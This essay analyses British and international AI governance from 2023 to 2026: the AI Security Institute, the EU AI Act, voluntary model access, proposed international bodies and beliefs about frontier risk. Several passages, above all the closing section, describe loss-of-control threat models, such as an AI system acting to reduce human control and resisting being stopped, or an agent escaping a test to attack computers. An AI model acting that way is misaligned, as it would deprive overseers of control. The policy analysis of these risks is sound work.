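Ministers also had good reason to want something faster than a law. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the government proposed a regulator for online harms in April 2019 and later gave the job to Ofcom, the existing communications regulator. The resulting Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, four and a half years after the proposal. Sunak promised the AI institute in a speech that same day and launched it a week later. But a government can set up an institute while it drafts a bill, so the need for speed doesn't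 explain why ministers put the bill off.

The best-documented explanation is that Britain wanted to attract investment and differ from the EU. In 2021 Oliver Dowden, then responsible for digital policy, described Brexit as a "fresh opportunity" to set the direction of digital regulation and promised a "pro-innovation" approach. "Pro-innovation" reappeared in the title of the white paper. After two years of promising lighter rules than the EU's, ministers would have found it awkward to announce a licensing authority.

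The approaching election may have discouraged ministers too. Sunak had to hold one by January 2025, so a bill announced in November 2023 would have had little more than a year to pass. Ministers didn't give this as a reason, and the MPs on the science committee thought it was a reason to hurry. Labour would probably have supported a short bill, since it went into the election promising its own AI law.

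At the launch, the UK government listed OpenAI and DeepMind among the institute's supporters, and the trade body techUK also welcomed it. This shows that the plan suited them, but not that they had asked for it instead of a law. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for licences in May, and staff from three leading developers had helped write the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The companies may have felt safe asking for rules they didn't expect to get. Even so, Sunak could have quoted several of them in support of a modest bill.

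The documents suggest that the older policy kept a regulator off the agenda, while the shortage of knowledge and time made an institute attractive. The election and the companies' preferences probably made this choice easier, but there is less evidence that they caused it.

### The European alternative

The EU was in the last stage of negotiating its AI Act when the summit took place. The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, with duties that depended mainly on how people would use an AI system. ChatGPT exposed a gap in the proposal, because its developer could not know all its uses in advance. The European Parliament therefore added duties for foundation models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted in November and asked for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral. The negotiators reached a deal in December, five weeks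 after the summit.

Under the final act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of Biden's, and outside estimates suggest GPT-4 had already passed it. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can demand access to the model and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

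| Arrangement | Must a developer report a new frontier model? | Can the authority demand access? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's existing regulators | No | Only under the laws for their own fields | Only for some products, such as medical devices |
| The British institute | No | No | No |
| The proposal by Anderljung and colleagues | Yes | Yes, through outside scrutiny | Yes, if governments adopt licensing |
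| The EU's AI Act | Yes, above a threshold | Yes | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

Both sides of the British argument could find support in this history. The Commission drafted its law before it understood foundation models, and negotiators had to rewrite part of it in a hurry, much as Sunak might have predicted. But they did rewrite it, and they left much of the technical detail to a code of practice that experts finished later. The law was also slow to take effect, with duties for general-purpose models applying from August 2025 and the power to fine their developers from August 2026, by which time the British institute had been testing models for more than two years. Britain could have had the institute working while Parliament considered a law.

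However, a British law would have had less effect on AI developers. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets and America's direct influence over the industry. A developer willing to accept unwelcome conditions to sell to 450 million people in the EU might not accept them to reach 70 million in Britain.

### The record of voluntary access

The weakness of relying on developers' goodwill became public within six months. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not given the institute access to their models before release, though Google DeepMind appeared to be an exception. The institute had said in February that pre-deployment testing had begun, but had not named the models. Both accounts could be true if it had tested models from only one or two companies. In May the Commons science committee wanted the government to name any developer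 that had refused access and to publish the developer's reasons.

Access then improved. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June, and late in the year the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version and OpenAI's o1. The best evidence for the voluntary approach came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because of its hacking abilities. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States that received the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Britain had no legal claim to the model, so Anthropic presumably shared it because the institute's testers were skilled and it valued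 their opinion.

Five months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, told the chair of a Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. He also pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the withheld model in the Commons on 9 September. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reported that Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, agreed that AI posed risks to national security.

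Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the companies restored access after 17 days. That figure seems to be the time between two newspaper reports, so the real interruption may have been longer or shorter. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

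The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not give a full list. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes his account of how the government had kept its access. Although the companies had first promised access in 2023, officials had worked for weeks with the US government and the developers to keep it, at a gathering the King held for AI companies in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. Narayan warned that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

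A British law might not have prevented the dispute. If the White House asks an American company to withhold a model and British law requires the company to share it, the company has to refuse one of the two governments, probably the British one. Parliament could forbid the sale of untested models in Britain, but that threat is weak when a developer is offering its model only to selected partners. A legal right of access would be more useful in ordinary cases, such as when a company is short of time or doesn't want bad news before a launch. Sunak had treated access in 2023 as a matter between the government and the companies, but by 2026 it also depended on the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute should keep testing models but rely less on seeing them early, for example by helping British testing firms to grow.

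### The promised law

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won the election in July, its government included the aim in the King's Speech but did not list a bill. There was still no bill by December 2025. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article, blamed competing priorities and suggested that the institute should become the regulator.

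Meanwhile, the government was describing the institute as a scientific body. When Kyle explained its change of name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, he said that its staff were scientists, not politicians, and that their work was rooted in partnerships with the companies (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

Outside government, the case for compulsory rules had grown stronger. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) reports that in May 2024, 25 leading researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked governments to replace voluntary evaluations with compulsory risk assessments. They also wanted developers to produce "safety cases", structured arguments that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. Aviation regulators already use these. When nobody understands a model well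 enough to say whether it is dangerous, Sunak wanted the government to study it first, whereas the researchers wanted its developer to show that it is safe. But a convincing safety case needs much of the same missing science.

Two parliamentary committees called for legislation in the autumn of 2026. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, asked for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praised the institute but found ten gaps in the system around it, including no legal right to see models, no duty to report incidents and no power to stop a release. The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access, or any action when the institute and a company disagreed about safety.

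The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the committee's proposal. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, the institute would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could pause dangerous training, delay a release or suspend a service. The committee wanted a bill in the next parliamentary session.

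Developers may speak more freely to an institute that is separate from the regulator, because its scientists can't punish them. Those scientists also won't be tempted to defend licences they granted themselves. But people who can test frontier models are scarce and expensive, so a separate regulator would have to compete with the institute for them or rely on its findings. If those findings could lead to a ban, companies might become as guarded with the institute as with the regulator.

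The companies' public position had also changed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published principles for AI legislation in November that included measures that sounded compulsory, such as risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. By then, company opposition was a weaker excuse for not having a law, even if it had once been the main obstacle.

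Ministers remained cautious. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that he had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. The government's cybersecurity bill, then before Parliament, would make essential services such as hospitals and power companies report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government would learn of AI-assisted attacks through these reports, but not of a dangerous model that a developer had not yet released.

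On 29 November, the institute's directors sent the prime minister an unusually direct warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which Downing Street published the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these would be adequate for much more capable systems. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute was doing the job Sunak had given it of keeping ministers informed.

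The institute was also close to the centre of government. A Cabinet Office spokesperson had answered questions about it in September, and Burnham had given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table, though the institute was still listed on its website as part of DSIT.

Burnham read from the letter to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. He planned to set up and chair a cabinet committee on AI and to try to agree international safeguards in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Budget had already put another £500 million towards testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Among other international safeguards, Burnham proposed that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, but he did not announce a bill to give the institute that right in Britain. He asked the companies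 to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models.

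## Why did the summit lead to national institutes and not an international body?

An international body for frontier AI would have needed rules that governments agreed on and, depending on its role, inspectors, shared secrets or a lot of money. Very little of this existed in November 2023. Governments could still have started negotiations at Bletchley Park, but the documents they published there contain no plan for such a body. No government gave its reasons, so any explanation is partly inference.

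### Inspection

OpenAI published the best-known proposal for an international body, *Governance of superintelligence*, on 22 May 2023. In it, Sam Altman and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI far more capable than people. The agency would cover projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Altman and his colleagues hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this practical, since a large data centre's electricity use is hard to hide.

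The proposal would have required little of OpenAI in the short term. The company thought that existing systems, including its own, carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies and did not need the proposed oversight. OpenAI also suggested that companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of the scheme, followed by individual countries. An institute in London that tested models with their developers' agreement was consistent with this plan.

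António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said on 12 June that he would favour a global AI agency like the nuclear one, but that only member states could create it (The New Arab, *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*). Fortune (2023) reported that he also planned to appoint an advisory board on AI in September. Guterres (2023) mentioned a planned accord on the global governance of AI too (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). He announced the advisory board on 26 October, the day Rishi Sunak promised a British institute. The board's 39 members could make recommendations but had no power to carry out inspections.

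An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear inspection is that missing uranium is easier to detect than a stolen copy of an AI model. If a country declares 500 kilograms of uranium and inspectors find 450, they know that some is missing, but a thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place. A tester who finds nothing dangerous in a model may have asked the wrong questions. The IAEA also cannot make a government comply. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. Watson rejected OpenAI's comparison within weeks of OpenAI making it, in *IAEA AI model has already failed*.

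*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) compared inspection with other ways to monitor countries. The group came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, and included Yoshua Bengio. Governments could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change, or an international body could check each country's rules. The most intrusive option was to send inspectors to large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive, partly because governments would worry about inspectors passing secrets to their rivals. Negotiators had struggled to agree on how to verify the ban on chemical weapons, and had failed to do so for biological weapons.

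### Joint research

Ian Hogarth proposed an international laboratory in April, two months before he became chair of the Taskforce. His Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023), described a few private companies racing towards a technology they did not know how to control. He wanted experts to build it together at a highly secure site he called "the Island". Governments would ban attempts to build it elsewhere, and nobody could sell a system until it was provably safe. His model was CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments have run jointly since 1954.

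CERN's members share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, but AI companies were already building the equivalent with private money. By Hogarth's count, at least eight organisations had raised $20 billion between them in 2023, roughly 150 times the Taskforce's £100 million. Governments would have had to take over or forbid these companies' most advanced work to create the Island.

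Ho and colleagues considered a more modest laboratory that would study how to make AI safe. It would still need powerful computers and access to companies' models, in some cases including the weights, and companies might not trust an international staff with that access. The laboratory could also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they might be more useful. Ho and colleagues thought that Britain's Taskforce, then three months old, could develop into a multilateral research effort, but it became a national one.

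### Scientific consensus

In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called in the Financial Times for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its independent experts would tell governments what AI could do and what was likely to come next. They would have no power over companies, so governments could support the idea without agreeing on any rules.

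Ho and colleagues thought an international panel of AI experts would be worthwhile but doubted that it could easily reach a consensus. The latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had 234 authors from 66 countries, who drew on 14,000 scientific papers. There was much less research on the risks of advanced AI, and experts disagreed about whether AI could cause human extinction. Governments might also nominate people who would defend national interests. Giving every region a seat would make the panel more legitimate but might make it harder for members to agree on anything useful. Ho and colleagues suggested that a less formal group of advisers might keep up with the technology better.

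### Certification of countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) made the most detailed proposal. It called for an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the government did so properly. Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities, and a government can close its airspace to airlines from a country with poor oversight.

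Suppose one country requires its developers to have their models tested and a second does not. Under this proposal, a firm in the second country that built accounting software on an untested model could not sell it in any country that had joined the scheme. Members could also refuse to sell AI chips to the second country. Its companies would then have a reason to ask their own government for stricter rules. Members could make enforcing these trade bans a condition of certification, so that a government that stopped enforcing them would lose its own access to the market.

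National officials would inspect companies, so the companies' secrets would mostly stay in their home countries. The organisation could inspect companies directly for small countries that could not afford a regulator. Trager and colleagues also outlined possible standards, including licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. This threshold is a hundredth of the one Joe Biden chose in October, and low enough to cover GPT-4.

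Ho and colleagues discussed another way to persuade countries to join. An international partnership could supply advanced AI to poorer members, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, supplies vaccines. But a model that helps scientists design medicines might also help someone design a poison, so the partnership could spread the dangers it was meant to control.

### What existed in November 2023

| Function | Proposed by | Model | What it needed | What existed |
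|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | OpenAI | IAEA | An agreement among states, inspectors, access to secrets, reliable tests | A few small testing teams |
| Joint research | Hogarth | CERN | Billions of dollars, shared computers, companies' models | National research money and a planned supercomputer in Bristol |
| Scientific consensus | Suleyman and Schmidt | Climate panel | Experts, a small staff, governments' support | All three, on a small scale |
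| Certification | Trager and colleagues | Civil aviation | Agreed standards, national regulators, trade laws | No agreed standards and few relevant regulators |

A scientific panel was the only international body governments were equipped to set up, and they started something like one at the summit. Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify countries depended on enough agreement about minimum standards. In 2023 nobody could reliably show that a model lacked a dangerous ability, so an inspector would have struggled to say whether a developer had passed. Britain also had no regulator for frontier AI, so it could not have earned a certificate, even though it might have hosted the organisation issuing them.

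This explains why no agency opened in November, but not why governments made no plan for one. Trager and colleagues had called for such a plan, in which a global summit would set milestones and governments would agree on the organisation's structure within six months.

### China at the summit

Britain's invitation to China was controversial at home. Sunak defended it in his speech of 26 October, arguing that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, still urged him to withdraw it. Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister for science and technology, came to Bletchley Park, and China supported the declaration on the first day but not the testing statement on the second.

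Relations between the United States and China were poor. On 17 October the US government tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. The next day Xi Jinping launched an initiative on AI governance that backed talks at the UN about an international institution. China would naturally prefer the UN as a forum because it had allies there and a veto in the Security Council.

Trager and colleagues explain why rivalry makes international oversight harder in AI than it did in nuclear power. The five permanent members of the Security Council all had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop other countries from getting them, so they shared an interest in a strong IAEA. In AI, one great power might use an inspectorate to learn about another's best companies. The great powers do share an interest in preventing a catastrophe and in keeping dangerous models away from small groups.

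In his April essay, Hogarth treated China as less of an obstacle. He thought American chip controls would keep it from racing ahead, and that the Communist Party was unlikely to let a company build something more powerful than Xi. But if China was too far behind to compete, the US government had less reason to bargain with it.

The dispute over China's invitation, the chip controls and China's absence from the testing statement are all documented, but that they prevented an international agency is an inference. Rivalry convincingly explains why there is no worldwide inspectorate. It is a poor explanation for why the ten countries and the European Union that backed the testing statement did not create a joint institute.

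### Secrets and the location of the companies

Secrecy would have complicated even an institute run jointly by allies, because some tests depended on classified knowledge. Trager and colleagues feared that an international body's staff might leak technical secrets or that hackers might steal them, and warned that even a written standard could reveal too much.

They also thought people could overstate the problem of secrecy. Tests for bias reveal little sensitive information, and some tests for dangerous behaviour need no knowledge of how a company built its model. Britain and the United States already shared intelligence that was far more sensitive. Secrecy was a good reason to keep some tests national, but an international institute could have done the rest.

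The location of the companies probably mattered more, although no minister said so. Most leading developers were American, so the US government could deal with them directly and had little to gain by giving other countries a right to inspect them. Britain had more to gain from such a right, but asking three companies for access was much quicker than persuading 27 other governments.

This concentration might not last. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance fell about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. Companies in dozens of countries could then afford to train one, and agreements with a handful of American firms would not cover them.

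### Time and the wish to lead

Nobody could have negotiated and ratified a treaty creating an international body in time for Bletchley Park. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, 21 weeks before it opened. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency took more than three years to set up, from President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to July 1957.

Lack of time can't explain why the plans didn't include even an international body founded without a treaty. Governments can set one up that way, and Trager and colleagues give the example of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections. They also suggest that a few countries could begin and let others join later.

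Britain wanted to lead on AI. In 2018, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, a House of Lords committee proposed that the country host a global summit on AI ethics by the end of 2019. In its 2021 strategy, the government promised to make Britain "a global AI superpower". On 12 June 2023, the day Guterres backed an international agency, Sunak told a London technology conference that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

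The summit could have led to an international body with its headquarters in London. A national institute was easier, since Sunak could announce it without the agreement of other governments and take the credit before an election. The United States announced its own institute a day before his opened, which suggests that it did not intend to let a British body test American companies' models on its behalf.

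American interests therefore seem the most likely reason that allies did not set up a joint institute. The evidence is circumstantial. The companies were based in the United States, and the US government set up its own institute and accepted no duty to share results. No published document shows that the US government refused an offer of a joint institute.

### The report and the later summits

The summit did produce some international work, and Bengio's report was the part that most resembled one of the proposed bodies. An interim version by 75 experts appeared in May 2024, just over six months after Britain commissioned it. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. China and the United States were among the 30 countries that nominated advisers for the first edition.

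The report resembles the informal panel that Ho and colleagues thought might be quicker. Governments comment on drafts but, unlike with the climate panel, do not approve the summary line by line. This saves time and protects the scientists from political bargaining, but it also makes the findings easier for a government to ignore. TIME reported that the United States declined to back the second edition.

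The summits continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, with Geneva to follow in 2027. The official name changed from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi, as the hosts gave more attention to investment and development. Britain and the United States joined the ministers' statement in Seoul without China, but refused to sign the final statement in Paris, which China signed.

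### The network of institutes

In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to work towards a network of AI safety institutes. The same group had backed the testing statement six months earlier. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

Some members did not have a body called a safety institute. Araujo and colleagues expected Singapore to send its Digital Trust Centre and the EU its AI Office. They also describe a "Chinese AI Safety Network", a group of Chinese organisations with weak links to government. The network had published so little that Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether it did anything beyond what its members would have done anyway. It was not obvious whom the other countries should have invited in 2024, even if they had wanted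 a Chinese member.

Three members tried joint testing before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download, for general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in different languages. The trial was sensible because small differences in method can change a model's score. It also avoided the hardest problems an international inspectorate would face, since the model was already public and the tests did not involve weapons.

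In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety", which suited an American administration that had already removed the word from its own institute's name. It also fairly describes what the network does. The members compare methods and can publish joint results, but none has to accept another's findings or let the others test its companies' models.

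### First step or substitute

The institutes were a first step towards common testing methods. An international agency would need trained testers and tests that work in more than one country, and governments had almost none of either in early 2023. OpenAI and Trager et al. both expected national capacity to come before or alongside an international regime.

The national institutes have been a substitute for an international inspection body. No country has given the institutes' network any authority over its developers, and members have published no timetable for doing so. Ho and colleagues had warned that a club of like-minded countries makes decisions more easily but may find it harder to recruit others later. In July 2025, China proposed its own alternative, a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. There is little sign, however, that governments would have created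 an international agency if the institutes had not existed.

The UN has made more progress with scientific consensus. In September 2024, Guterres's advisory body recommended a scientific panel. It did not recommend an agency with enforcement powers, though it thought governments might need one if the risks grew. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, and a regular dialogue between governments. Both deal only with non-military AI. Ho and colleagues had worried in 2023 about the lack of an agreed science. This did not stop governments from setting up a panel, but it may still limit what the panel can agree on.

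American resistance has been harder to overcome. A month after that vote, Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI by international bodies. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. That September, Politico reported that the White House had asked companies to keep new models even from British testers, so it was unlikely to accept a worldwide inspectorate with Chinese staff any time soon.

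The United States and China have discussed AI despite their rivalry. Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel would let one government warn the other if, for example, an AI agent escaped from a test and attacked foreign computers. It does not require either country to let the other examine its models, which is probably one reason they could agree on it.

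## What beliefs about AI risk were built into the institutes?

The British government built its institute on five beliefs about AI risk. It thought that the gravest dangers come from the few most capable models, that danger depends on what a model can do, and that more computing power brings abilities nobody predicts. It also thought that only states can test for the worst misuse, and that the risk of losing control of AI deserves public money now. The fullest source for these beliefs is *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on capabilities and risks that the government published a week before the Bletchley Park summit. Officials acknowledged in the paper that experts disputed much of its argument. But a team of ten to fifteen researchers can't investigate every harm, so ministers had to act on some view of where the danger lay.

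The US government started with a broader view of risk. Kamala Harris wanted AI safety to cover everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones. But Joe Biden's reporting threshold applied only to models trained with enormous computing power, and it drew on much the same ideas as the British paper.

### The few most capable models

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, consulted more than 50 experts before writing *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), a longer companion to the discussion paper. The office expected future models to bring today's risks "with potential for larger impact and scale", and expected only a few companies to have the resources to build them. A new model that writes better code than any before it may help an attacker in ways that older models couldn't, so it makes sense to test that model first.

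However, less capable models spread further. Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023 that Abu Dhabi's government had just funded an open model that rivalled GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. His company had adapted Meta's Llama 2 within days, and people had downloaded the result about 300,000 times in a month. Ian Hogarth told the same hearing that GPT-3 had been the only model of its size when OpenAI trained it, and that there were now more than 100. The government accepted in the discussion paper that anyone could cheaply remove the safety features from such a model and run it in private. A fairly good model is enough for a gang to write fraudulent emails, and nobody can switch off a copy the gang runs itself.

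The focus on general-purpose models also left out specialised ones. The government excluded AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, from the discussion paper's scope. Yet it warned in the same paper that biological design tools were often open source and therefore hard to safeguard. The institute's remit later included harmful narrow systems, which partly closed this gap.

The best defence of focusing on frontier models is that they show what everyone will have soon. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the usual lag for open models at four to eight months. If the lag is six months and the institute finds in January that a new model can break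 into a hospital's network, hospitals have until about July before anyone can download a similar model. That warning is useful if hospitals act on it. But the short lag also means that agreements with a handful of companies can delay the spread of a dangerous ability without preventing it.

### The model as the thing to examine

The Government Office for Science wrote that a model's risks come from "its capabilities, and how it is used". Most of the institute's early tests examined capabilities, which a tester can study in a laboratory.

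The best-known objection came from *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan had been one of eight experts who commented on the government's discussion paper. He and Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing who is using it and where. Their main example was a phishing email, which might remind an employee of a deadline and ask her to open an attachment. The email is harmless or criminal depending on the attachment's contents, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop the model from writing any phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails altogether.

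Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about biological weapons. They argued that most of an attacker's questions would be ordinary biology questions, and that the hardest work would be getting materials, growing cells without killing them and spreading the result. They therefore wanted most defences to be outside the model. Email scanners, for example, can catch a phishing message whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

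In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some protections work best in the model and others in the systems around it, and that blanket rules against either were unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded part of this. They thought models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, for example, because such images are harmful however they are used. They also said their argument applied less strongly to accidents and bias than to misuse.

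Their essay is a weaker objection to the British institute than its title suggests. They wanted red-teaming to continue, led by outsiders, as an early warning of what attackers could do. A developer that finds its model can carry out a complete cyberattack may be unable to fix the problem and would then have to admit to selling a tool for hackers, so it has an incentive not to look very hard. A government tester with nothing to sell doesn't have that incentive. The British institute had also already declined to certify models as safe. The objection applies more to what the institute didn't do, because a body that studies models learns little about whether hospitals have good backups or banks have good fraud checks.

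The case of Claude Mythos Preview supports both sides. Anthropic withheld the model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, so measuring what it could do mattered. But the company responded by restricting who could use it, which is a protection outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2024 that open models added little risk in one area of cybersecurity, the automated search for software flaws. Their judgement was about the models of the time, and it would be unwise to apply it to a model that has completed a 32-step simulated attack.

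### Computing power and surprise

Hogarth told the peers about "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, and summed up its claim as being that only using more computing power matters in the long run. The government estimated in the discussion paper that the computing power used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade. It also accepted that scaling laws could not predict which new skills a model would gain. The institute's mission to "minimise surprise" reflects this expectation that new models will do things nobody planned.

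Some of the evidence for sudden abilities may come from how researchers measured them, as Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued in 2023 in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* If a model has to give a ten-digit answer and has an independent 50% chance of getting each digit right, it gets the whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰). At 80% per digit, it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, it succeeds 60% of the time. A tester who marks only complete answers will see a useless model suddenly become competent, even though marking each digit would show steady improvement.

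The government noted in the discussion paper that the interpretation of sudden jumps was contested. The Government Office for Science added that some experts explained the new abilities as models following instructions or matching patterns in their training data.

For an attacker, though, a partial answer is often useless. If each step of a 32-step attack works 90% of the time, the whole attack works about 3% of the time. At 97% per step, that rises to 38%, and at 99%, to 72%. The danger really does jump, even though the underlying skill improves gradually. Testers should therefore score complete attacks to judge the present danger, and individual steps to anticipate future danger.

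The trends have been more regular than the language of surprise implied. In its December 2025 report, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. A government can plan around such a trend, but it may change, and it can't be used to predict which new kinds of task a model will master.

The emphasis on computing power during training now looks less justified. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that policymakers had chosen a threshold of 10²⁶ operations "rather arbitrarily". Since late 2024, developers have also made large gains by training models to reason at length before answering, which uses more computing power for each question. A threshold based only on training can miss such improvements. The government partly anticipated this in 2023, when it listed better prompts, better tools and extra fine-tuning as cheap ways to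 make an existing model more capable.

### Tests that only a state can run

The UK government drew on intelligence assessments for the discussion paper, according to its *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Hogarth told the peers that some of the challenges were "fundamentally matters of national security". He wanted his AI researchers to work with state employees who had spent their careers defending the country from cyber and biological attacks. The government went further in its founding paper for the institute, claiming that only governments could run evaluations on such matters.

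The Taskforce's own contracts are evidence against that claim. It paid private firms to test for cyberattacks and to study biological risks, and RAND published its trial of attack planning. Secrecy also makes weak tests harder to spot. Outsiders could see that RAND's trial had too few teams to detect a moderate effect only because RAND published its scores. The government admitted in the discussion paper that it was unclear whether frontier models added anything to an ordinary web search, because studies had not yet controlled for this. It had therefore put biological weapons near the top of its list of risks before it had good public evidence that chatbots made them easier to build.

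It is easier to defend the more modest belief that states are needed when testing relies on information that private experts may lack, and that firms and universities can do much of the rest. A private biologist, for example, can judge whether a chatbot's advice is accurate, but may not know that it closely resembles a plot the police stopped last year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point to reports in 2026 of AI agents hacking governments and of terrorists trying to weaponise language models, so ministers had good reason to worry about national security. But they also describe growing competition for the institute from American non-profits, which suggests that a state is not the only body that can test well.

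The national security argument also put Britain at a disadvantage. Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor, had urged the government to work on defence-related AI with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, especially Canada. He warned the Lords that "the United States can ignore one of us on our own". Three years later the White House wanted American agencies to see new models before the British institute did. British ministers had justified their institute by treating AI testing as a matter of national security, but the same reasoning gives the government of the country where a company is based a strong argument for testing its models first.

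### Losing control

In the discussion paper, the government described two ways in which people might lose control of AI. They might hand over more and more decisions because AI systems made them better or more cheaply, until taking the decisions back became too difficult. For example, a company might let an AI system run its supply chain and find five years later that none of its staff knew how to do the job. Or an AI system might itself act to reduce human control. It would need both a tendency to do this and the ability to succeed when people tried to stop it.

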